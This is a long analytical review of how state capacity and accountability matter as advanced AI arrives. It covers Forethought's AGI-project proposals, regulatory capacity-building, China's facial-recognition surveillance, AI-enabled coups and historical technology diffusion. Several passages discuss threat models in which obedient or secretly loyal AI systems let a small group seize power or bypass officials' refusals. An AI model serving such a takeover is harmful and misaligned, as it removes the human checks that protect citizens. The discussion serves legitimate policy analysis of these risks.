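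### Whose institutions would still matter

A reset could make governance unimportant everywhere, or it could make the governance of one or two states matter to everyone. The equation for the persistence and reset models can be extended to separate these cases:

Yᵢ = ρGᵢ + λG* + uᵢ

The subscript i marks a country, and Y, ρ, G and u mean the same as before. G* is the governance of whichever state or coalition controls the most advanced AI, and λ (lambda) is how much G* affects country i. In a complete reset, ρ and λ are both close to 0. If a few powers control AI, ρ may be small for most countries while λ is large.

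Comparing countries with one another would not reveal λ, because at any one time they all face the same leading country. Researchers might find that governance scores no longer predicted which countries did well and wrongly conclude that governance no longer mattered, when a single country's institutions could be affecting billions of people who had no vote there. At present that country would most likely be the United States.

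This is why Forethought focuses so much on who would run the first AGI project. It prefers a government-led project to a private one, because a company's AGI might answer to its chief executive, and corporate boards aren't designed to restrain political power. It prefers several governments to one, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. It would limit membership to democracies, with fixed voting weights and an agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. Forethought argues that the chance of a world government makes these features more desirable, but doesn't present them as a complete case for such a project.

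Part of the reasoning is numerical. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The number of people represented is weak evidence of whether a coalition would treat outsiders fairly, which is what most countries would care about.

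Forethought proposes promising outsiders large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, partly so that they don't steal the models or attack the project. But a small group could seize power in the leading country and, as Forethought notes in its work on growth, use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The promises would then depend on whether courts, legislatures or partner governments could still hold that group to them.

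## The view that capacity should be built now for use during the transition

Good government could matter a great deal during the transition even if few of today's institutions outlast it. Governments will have to decide who may run the most advanced systems, what armies may do with them and who owns the proceeds. Some of those decisions may be very hard to reverse. If a competent foreign ministry negotiates a treaty on sharing power, the treaty could still hold long after AI has replaced the ministry. So even people who expect ρ to end up close to 0 can have reason to build capacity now.

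### Problems that later AI systems could not solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to compress about a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate the effect on governments, they imagine the last hundred years running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People and institutions would not speed up to match. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice.

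One objection is that superintelligent AI could solve these problems itself if it is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people want, and that the problems hardly matter if it isn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and they think most work on nanotechnology can wait too.

But some problems will arise before AI can help with them. A small group might use only moderately capable AI to take over a country. That group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

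Some opportunities will also disappear. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will have it. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one had won, it would have little reason to share.

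Other solutions take years to put in place, because new institutions and treaties need long negotiations, leaders serve terms of several years, and people need time to learn about the issues they will have to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would shorten all of these delays by much. They conclude that slow institutions can be improved only if the work starts before the intelligence explosion.

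The argument for building capacity now is brief, and it is more convincing for some kinds of capacity than for others. AI might draft a treaty in an hour, but the two governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it. Legal authority and working relationships between agencies are slow to build for similar reasons. Analytical skill may be different. If AI will soon do most of an auditor's work, training thousands more auditors now may be largely wasted effort.

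Governments would still need people able to use the AI. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models in early 2025. They recommend changing the rules that cause this, training staff early and ending hiring procedures that reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

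The most detailed plan for building capacity in advance comes from two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to become able to regulate well. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to handle them.
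3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The urgency depends mostly on the fourth assumption, because a government that could set up a competent AI regulator in six weeks could wait.

Winter and Bullock share some of the concerns of people who would leave AI to the market. They think overregulation of nuclear energy probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear weapons are, governments will step in eventually. An unprepared government might then be needlessly harsh, or burden companies without protecting anyone.

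They also reject the precautionary approach, which in its strictest form would ban development until companies could prove it safe. They argue that this approach leaves out the harm regulation can do, including any disasters that AI might have prevented, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries anyway. Writing detailed rules in advance is also risky, because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete.

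They would first build the government's capacity to get information from AI companies. Companies would publish their safety policies and share more sensitive details confidentially with a government agency, and the law would protect employees who warned the agency about serious dangers. One reporting rule, proposed under President Biden, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors could later check whether companies followed their own policies.

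Winter and Bullock consider staff even more important. They want agencies to hire more experts than current rules require, so that enough people are available in an emergency. They also suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists whom the government could call in. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but they think even Britain spends far too little.

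Agencies would also need legal authority that they can adapt. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had SB 1047 become law, changing the threshold would have required another law, whereas a regulator with the power to define which models are covered could have updated it much faster.

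### The value of being able to decide later

Suppose a government funds a laboratory that can test AI models. Next year, it could find out whether a new model helps people make biological weapons before deciding whether to ban it, restrict it or do nothing. Without the laboratory, it would have to guess. The ability to choose with better information has value, known as option value, even if every model turns out to be harmless.

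Caleb Watney, who leads public policy work at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the same argument by analogy with fire extinguishers, which people buy without expecting a fire. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), he estimates that a fully capable CAISI would cost only about $84 million a year. He wants institutions to be both capable, with the money, staff and legal powers to achieve their goals, and wise, which includes recognising what they don't know and keeping their mistakes correctable. He also separates disagreements about values, which democracies have to negotiate, from disagreements about which future is coming, which governments can handle by hedging.

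Waiting has option value only if useful information arrives while there is still time to act on it. If the first clear evidence of a danger is the disaster itself, a government that waits for evidence has in effect chosen not to prevent the disaster. People who favour precaution think some AI risks are like this, and Winter and Bullock concede that reasonable people can disagree with them about stricter regulation.

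They go much further than Watney's example, though, and argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open. Even if the money has a 95% chance of being wasted, they say, a 5% chance of improving how the most important invention in history turns out would justify it a thousand times over. This argument works well for something as cheap as CAISI, but not as a general rule, because the value of that 5% chance depends on the size of the improvement, which could be tiny. The argument also supports almost any measure that might help a little, so a finance minister can't use it to choose between them.

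Winter and Bullock write about the United States and the European Union, which can afford to build a lot of capacity that might go to waste. Poorer countries would have to give up more to build it. Even Europe will find it much harder than the United States to learn about risks from the most advanced models, because most frontier AI companies are American.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

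A country with no influence over AI developers can still reduce the damage their products do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. If criminals use AI to attack a power grid, for instance, a country can make attacks harder to attempt, stop more of them from succeeding, or restore power faster afterwards.

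Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which institutions identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. The results feed into the next assessment. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at repeating this cycle, so their resilience is a kind of capacity. Winter and Bullock's information-gathering would mostly serve the first step of the cycle.

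The cycle can be very slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood, and the causes of harm from AI are often less direct. Bernardi and colleagues worry most about harm that becomes permanent if nobody stops it early. For example, mass unemployment could destabilise a society, and restoring order might be much harder than helping workers when jobs first start to disappear.

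The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. One reason may be that so many people share the benefits that no single organisation has enough incentive to pay for the work, an argument reported in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026). This is a fairly standard case for public funding, and it doesn't depend on fast AI progress.

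Some people who expect a more gradual transition also want to reform institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. With Rishi Bommasani, they have since founded a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those improvements.

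Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster, whereas some people treat the delay as proof that AI's effects will be limited. This makes institutional reform a way to gain more from AI as well as to avoid harm.

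This makes the case for reform less dependent on any one forecast, but people who expect gradual change may want different reforms from those who expect abrupt change. If change is gradual, governments can learn from their mistakes. They also have less reason to build capacity for emergencies that may never come, so they might do better to spend the money on the drug regulator.

### Whether the capacity would work when needed

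A government can have capacity and not use it, or prepare for the wrong crisis. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, recommends tracing whether relevant knowledge changed an official response, because research output and adoption figures only describe the resources available. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease that, like Covid-19, people could spread without symptoms.

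Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use the British case to argue for preparing capabilities that would help in many different crises. They built varied scenarios involving biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power, then judged whether particular government capabilities would help in each one and whether officials could use them in time. They thought that in most cases officials could not do so without specific preparation, especially in the loss-of-control and power-concentration scenarios.

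Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under almost every strategy they tried. But they judged that mobilising institutions could decide the outcome of a crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so lacking just one could make the response fail. The ratings are the team's own judgements, cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, and number no more than two for each, and the team doesn't rely much on the exact ranking. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that almost any small improvement is worth paying for.

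Winter and Bullock's safeguards against abuse may leave a government without the powers it needs to contain a dangerous system. They deliberately don't propose broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They thought the US government already appeared to be abusing such powers in its dispute with the AI company Anthropic over a military contract. Instead they favour capacity that is hard to turn against citizens, such as skill at testing models, and suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

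Libertarians also worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals give officials information and staff but little power to coerce. Bullock (2026) later adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad that the government can target it well. Another objection is that flexible rules bypass democratic debate. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something worse, such as a secret crash programme to build AI.

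Supervision by politicians helps less when the politicians are the problem. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which had handled much technology regulation. The president can now fire its members at will, and the reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff. Such capacity had already proved fragile when officials abandoned the reporting rule for AI companies after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Watney's answer is to win enough support in both parties that new governments revise institutions rather than tear them down. That may be the right goal, but it is much harder than hiring experts.

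Industry could also gain too much influence. Companies support several of these proposals, including more money for CAISI, either because everyone benefits or because the proposals constrain them so little. Watney would let engineers move from AI companies into government and back, which would bring in scarce skills but might make officials reluctant to upset a future employer. He warns that industry could also gain influence if a crisis comes before policymakers have experts and well-vetted proposals to draw on, because their options may then be symbolic laws, a badly aimed overreaction or rules that industry has written. Winter and Bullock argue that private regulation can't replace public capacity, because the leading proposals still need a competent government office to license the private regulators and because a group of companies can't force a reckless competitor to follow its standards.

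Capacity might come too late. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin to improve itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months. Governments can sometimes move quickly in a crisis, as when the United States created NASA within a year of Sputnik's launch. However, NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics agency, so the example also supports building capacity in advance.

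Watney suggests writing legislation before a crisis, giving two or three competing organisations the same task, and building technical institutions outside government that the government could absorb later. Building them outside would avoid some of the delays in public hiring. But an outside organisation can't order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, and a government could only do so if lawmakers had given it that power in time. Lawmakers have not even fully funded CAISI so far, and Watney blames this largely on inertia and a lack of political attention.

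## The view that capable states are dangerous unless they are accountable

Some people argue that state capacity helps or harms depending on who controls it, and that "more capacity" is the wrong goal on its own. Plans to build capacity usually assume that the government will use it for its citizens' benefit, but a database that lets officials pay unemployment benefit within a day also shows them where everyone lives and works, and an agency that can trace AI companies' profits can also trace donations to the opposition. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that the debate about controlling AI has neglected who will control the people who control it.

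A simple equation separates adding capacity from adding accountability:

Y = aC + bA + dCA

In a simple model, capacity and accountability are both scored from zero upwards, and one more unit of capacity changes how well a country fares by a + dA. Here A is the country's accountability, a is the effect of extra capacity when accountability is zero, and d is how much each unit of accountability adds to that effect. If a is negative and d is positive, extra capacity harms a country when its accountability is below −a/d and helps when it is above. Someone who wants more capacity under any government is in effect assuming that a is positive. The disagreement is largely about whether a is positive or negative, but nobody has estimated a or d for advanced AI.

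### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson developed the best-known version of this view in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services, while a despotic one is strong enough to ignore or crush the society it governs. They argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between the two, where the state and organised society (such as unions, newspapers, parties and churches) have roughly equal power.

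A country stays in the corridor only if the state and society both keep growing stronger. When the state gains a new power, people have to organise to control it, and when they demand schools or pensions, the state has to become able to provide them. In the early twentieth century, factory work made it easier for people to organise in large numbers. Democratic states responded with social security and formal collective bargaining, which made those states larger and bound them more closely to the people they governed.

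*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the idea of the narrow corridor to AGI. (This is Justin Bullock, not Winter's co-author.) The paper gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them. The right balance also depends on a country's history, so copying another country's institutions often fails.

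AGI could push a country towards despotism by making it cheap to watch people. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, for example, an American regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. AI that monitored every street camera could hold human drivers to the same standard. Automation could also centralise power within the government. If one system makes decisions that thousands of officials used to make, whoever instructs the system controls all those decisions.

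The state could also become too weak relative to society, if AGI spreads to companies, criminals and private citizens faster than to the government. These groups could use it to hide money, invent identities, manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency. Even law-abiding people might have so many AI agents acting for them that officials could no longer follow what was happening.

Bullock and colleagues don't estimate which exit from the corridor is more likely, and the corridor framework includes no measure of how close a government is to either edge. A country might leave on both sides at once if its police could track protesters with imported software but its regulators didn't know how to inspect the company that sold it.

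### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that AI can strengthen an unaccountable government. It combines three kinds of records from China: news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020; about 3 million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, which show what local governments bought; and software registrations, which show what 7,837 facial-recognition companies produced. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

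They first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more AI, using the regression

AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = βUnrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

where i is a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) and t is a quarter of a year. The term γ removes permanent differences between prefectures, α removes changes that affect the whole country at once, and X stands for local conditions such as GDP and population. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest more than preparing for it.

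Some other local change could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest. To predict local unrest, they had an algorithm choose from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using only the predicted part of the unrest, they estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, so the smaller figure of about 0.20 may be closer to the truth.

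They also tested whether the AI reduced unrest. Comparing places with and without it would mislead, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead, they looked at weather that usually made unrest more likely, and checked whether it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the combination cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not clearly reduce it either. This last result makes it less likely that prefectures with more police AI were calmer just because their governments were modern and well run.

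The police contracts also helped the companies. After winning its first contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract was with another part of government, a large difference when only about 1% of them exported. Rival companies without contracts did not seem to suffer. In this industry, spending on repression funded innovation that made further repression easier, which counts against the idea that unaccountable governments eventually fall behind because they stifle innovation.

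The evidence that AI suppressed unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. Weather is close to random, but police forces choose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may have changed their methods in other ways. The count of unrest comes from news reports, so it could fall if surveillance made people afraid to talk to reporters. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less politically sensitive events, which partly answers this concern. They don't claim AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. They studied one technology in one country, with no democracy for comparison, so the study can't show how much difference courts or a free press would have made.

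### Countries with fewer checks

Other governments can buy such systems ready-made. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance technology such as facial recognition, especially after unrest. At least 75 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019. A government can have cameras and software delivered within months, so a weak state may acquire the most dangerous part of a capable state long before it develops independent judges and other checks, which it can't import.

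Governments can also find new uses for tools they adopted for good reasons. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Israel used phone tracking designed for counterterrorism to find people who might have caught the virus. Opponents challenged this in court, but in many poorer countries they would have had no independent court, privacy regulator or data protection law to rely on.

AI can help citizens watch the government too. In Ukraine, the campaign group Transparency International runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to find suspicious public contracts and passes complaints to regulators and the police. According to *AI's Political Impact*, DOZORRO has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017 and helped save billions of dollars.

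Evidence of wrongdoing doesn't always make officials more accountable. As convincing fakes become common, a minister can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In Mexico, researchers gave voters accurate but unfavourable information about how local governments had handled Covid-19, and the incumbents' share of the vote went up. Adding a short message against polarisation reversed this effect. For evidence to make officials accountable, voters have to be willing to act on it, and someone has to be able to punish those responsible.

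Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about poorer countries. It argues that AI may help institutions that already work reasonably well, for example with tax collection or checks on procurement, but make things worse where a small elite uses the state to enrich itself.

Surveillance is one of Rethink Priorities' main concerns. Some authoritarian governments, such as South Korea's during its industrialisation, had a kind of bargain with their citizens, who accepted limits on freedom in return for rising living standards. A ruler who can monitor critics and control information cheaply has less need to keep that bargain. Citizens also lose bargaining power if elites stop depending on their labour.

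Demand for minerals could have a similar effect by giving rulers money they don't have to raise from taxpayers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but remains one of the poorest countries. In Myanmar, Chinese demand drove a boom in rare earth mining after the 2021 military coup, and the revenue helped finance the regime. As conditions get worse, skilled people may emigrate, including employees the state needs and some of the people best placed to demand reform.

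These are mostly predictions from earlier research on development, not measurements of what AI has done. The mineral examples also show that a government can do harm without being very capable, so they are better evidence for the need for accountability than for the danger of capacity. The predictions come at a bad time for accountability, since the rule of law declined in about 68% of countries in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, up from 57% the year before.

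Rethink Priorities advises funders to support AI tools for government only where leaders have shown the political will to use them well. Otherwise a government may copy the outward form of good institutions without performing their functions, which development researchers call isomorphic mimicry. Political will is hard to judge from outside, though, because a president may be eager to build a national identity system either to run welfare payments honestly or to track opponents.

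### When officials can no longer refuse

Even a well-governed democracy could become more dangerous as it automated its administration. Officials, soldiers and police who receive an illegal order can refuse it, delay it, or tell a judge or a journalist, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems loyal only to the leader could do their work without providing this check, which could allow a very small group to seize power.

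Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 500 officials, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1%. If five such officials and an obedient AI system can carry it out, that chance is about 95%. Real officials influence one another, and many governments have found thousands of people willing to carry out terrible orders, so the need for cooperation was never a fully reliable check. But it has made plotters work much harder, because they have to win over or frighten so many people.

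China's police are still far from automated, but facial-recognition AI may have moved them slightly closer. Beraja and colleagues found that local forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

In principle, AI could provide a better check on leaders than people do. If every government AI system refused illegal orders, as Winter and Bullock propose, a leader couldn't turn to a more obedient clerk. But if the systems were all copies of one another, they would all obey if somebody changed their instructions. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend clear rules for how governments use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

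For now, an AI company may be the one that refuses a government's demands. Rethink Priorities describes how the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its AI, which could include mass surveillance of Americans. A company's refusal may protect citizens in a particular case, but they didn't elect the company and can't vote it out, so its rules can't replace a law that defines what the government may do.

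By this argument, high capacity is a risk even where courts and elections work well today, because an efficient government may automate first. A government that still relied on thousands of clerks would work more slowly but would be harder to capture.

### What weak states cannot prevent

A weak state doesn't leave people free, however. If the police can't stop armed groups, people live under whichever group controls their district. A government that can't investigate online fraud can't protect its citizens from criminals who use AI, and one that can't inspect an AI product has to rely on the claims of the company selling it. Rethink Priorities warns that AI companies facing stricter rules in rich countries may seek out places with weaker regulators, as tobacco and baby formula companies did.

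Companies have considerable power over capable governments too. According to *AI's Political Impact*, officials sometimes depend on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do, and companies can credibly threaten to leave a country because switching suppliers is expensive. Carvalho describes an extreme case where a few AI companies, closely tied to the American and Chinese security services, could punish whole countries by cutting off essential applications. He calls this a tail risk and sees competition policy as a critical tool against it.

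Courts and legislatures can protect people who work through ride-hailing and delivery apps, but they can't make the companies stay. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave, and a Dutch court ruled that Uber employed its drivers there. A state without effective courts could hardly have protected the drivers at all. Spain required delivery companies to treat couriers as employees, and Deliveroo left the country.

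Some failures that seem to come from a weak state also have other causes. Facebook's algorithms helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, where the company had invested little in moderating posts in Burmese. A better regulator might have acted sooner, but Myanmar's own army carried out much of the violence against the Rohingya, so a stronger state under the same generals could have made things worse.

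Accountability also depends on capacity. DOZORRO can find suspicious contracts because Ukraine records its procurement electronically, and DOZORRO's complaints matter only if somebody investigates them. If the state can't carry out policies, voters can replace the government and still get the same results.

The sign of *a* probably differs between kinds of capacity. Police facial recognition is likely to do harm where nobody can challenge its use. Better diagnosis of tuberculosis is likely to help under almost any government, and Rethink Priorities accepts that some AI for health and weather forecasting can reduce suffering without especially good institutions. So neither side has a good case for treating state capacity as a single thing to increase or hold back.

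### What each side would build first

People who worry most about despotic states would start with institutions that can check the government: independent courts, auditors, a data protection authority and a legislature that can examine what the police buy. Bullock and colleagues would add technology that lets an agency verify one fact about a person without seeing the rest of their records. They also want people to supervise the AI systems that make official decisions, and better ways for citizens to influence those decisions.

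Those who worry more about absent states would begin with reliable identity records, a tax office, police who can investigate cybercrime and a regulator with its own engineers. They could point out that criminals and companies won't wait for a country to perfect its constitution. Bullock and colleagues also take the danger of an absent state seriously, because they think a state that falls too far behind loses its legitimacy.

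Both sides should want working courts, a competent audit office and published procurement records, because these make the state more capable and easier to check. They would disagree most about national identity databases and surveillance systems. If these are built first, the officials who control them may be able to block later limits, but waiting for strong safeguards may leave people without benefits or protection for years. One compromise would be to pass the limits in the law that funds the system and, before officials come to depend on it, give an outside body the power to shut it down.

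## Whether capable states absorbed earlier technologies sooner

If governance determines who gains from AI, countries with capable governments should have put earlier technologies to use sooner than other countries with similar incomes. Economists have traced dozens of technologies over two centuries, from cotton spinning to mobile phones, and the prediction holds for some and fails for others. Technologies often reached a country quickly but were little used there for decades, so a study's results depend heavily on whether it measures arrival or use.

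### When technologies arrived and how much people used them

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, a delay economists call the adoption lag.

Few governments recorded when the first tractor or telephone arrived, so economists work out the date from how use grew later. A simple version of the growth curve is

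y(t) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Use rises steeply at first and then more gradually. If it is still rising steeply in one country when it has slowed in another, the first country probably started later. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right. A lower value of a moves it down, and it stays lower however long the country has had the technology.

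Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, call the height of the curve the intensity of use. They estimated lags and intensity for 25 technologies in 139 countries, allowing for the fact that larger economies buy more of everything. Their averages for six of the technologies were:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100%) |
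|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags have shrunk everywhere, and fastest in poorer countries. For each later year of invention, a technology's lag was about 1.1% shorter outside the West and 0.8% shorter within it. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years. But intensity of use outside the West fell relative to Western countries, by about 0.5% for each later year of invention.

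Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. Differences in when technologies arrived account for much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and differences in how intensively countries used them account for the widening in the twentieth. Late access to technology has therefore become less of a problem for poor countries than it was, and limited use of it a greater one.

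Governance could be part of the reason intensity diverged, but Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain the divergence. Their measure combines every obstacle specific to a technology, including taxes on it, scarce credit, interest groups and missing complements, such as roads for cars. Their estimates also depend on the shape they assume for the curve, and only 65% were plausible and precise enough to use.

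Some evidence suggests that obstacles to adoption depend more on the country than on the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries rank in much the same order for different technologies, so a country that used few telephones probably used few tractors. Poor government or poor schools could explain this pattern. They also found that use of a typical technology varies about five times as much as income per head, and that countries converge by about 4% a year within a typical technology. This convergence is compatible with the growing gap in intensity if late starters catch up part of the way and then, with newer technologies, level off further behind.

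Mobile networks might be an exception. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, added six recent technologies to the older data. They estimated that developing economies use 3G networks about as intensively as advanced ones (98%) and 4G networks more intensively (135%). They see this as strong evidence of leapfrogging, in which a country skips an older technology such as landlines. However, their network data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who have never owned a phone. For mobile phones and the internet, they put intensity at a little over 40% of the level in advanced economies, though those figures come from an older dataset and probably miss some recent catching up.

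So a study of coverage can find that poor countries have overtaken rich ones while a study of use finds them far behind. Even intensity measures absorption imperfectly, because two countries can have the same number of computers and get very different amounts of work out of them.

### What the Japanese government paid for

Using similar technology in 1910, Japan's modern cotton mills produced 96% to 98% as much per unit of capital as Britain's, while China's produced 66% to 79%. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), who cite these figures in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that Japan did unusually well because its government made Western technical knowledge available in Japanese.

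A search of library catalogues in 33 languages found that 84% of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from, and Japanese readers were not much better off. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton mill, couldn't read English, so he had to wait a year for his book on spinning to be translated into Dutch. The mill opened eleven years after a local lord hired him as an adviser.

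Japanese also had no words for many of the things in these books. If each translator invented different words, readers would struggle to follow any of them. The government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, whose staff produced an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. "Telegraph" became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". Private publishers had little reason to pay for technical translations, since a rival could paraphrase one and sell it. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the translators they could identify for technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

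To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues worked out which industries had most to learn from Britain. They turned the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852 into a list of numbers, P, recording how often each word or phrase appeared and giving less weight to common ones. They did the same for each industry's technical manuals, M, and compared the two:

score = (P · M) / (‖P‖ ‖M‖)

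The score is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Textile yarn scored highest, because its manuals were full of the machinery that British inventors had patented. Lead and spices scored near the bottom.

Between the early 1880s and about 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports about 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points faster. The pattern was similar but weaker in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages. Elsewhere, high-scoring industries tended to grow more slowly than others. Japan's pattern resembled the rest of Asia's until about 1890 and reversed only after the translations had accumulated.

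The timing counts against some rival explanations. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and introduced many of its other reforms by 1875, but manufactured goods made up only about a quarter of its exports until 1883. By 1896 they made up around 60%. However, education reforms take years to have an effect. About 40% of eligible boys attended school in 1874, and more than 90% were enrolled by 1890. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and founded an engineering college. High-scoring industries probably needed literate workers and trained engineers too, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the books from that of these programmes.

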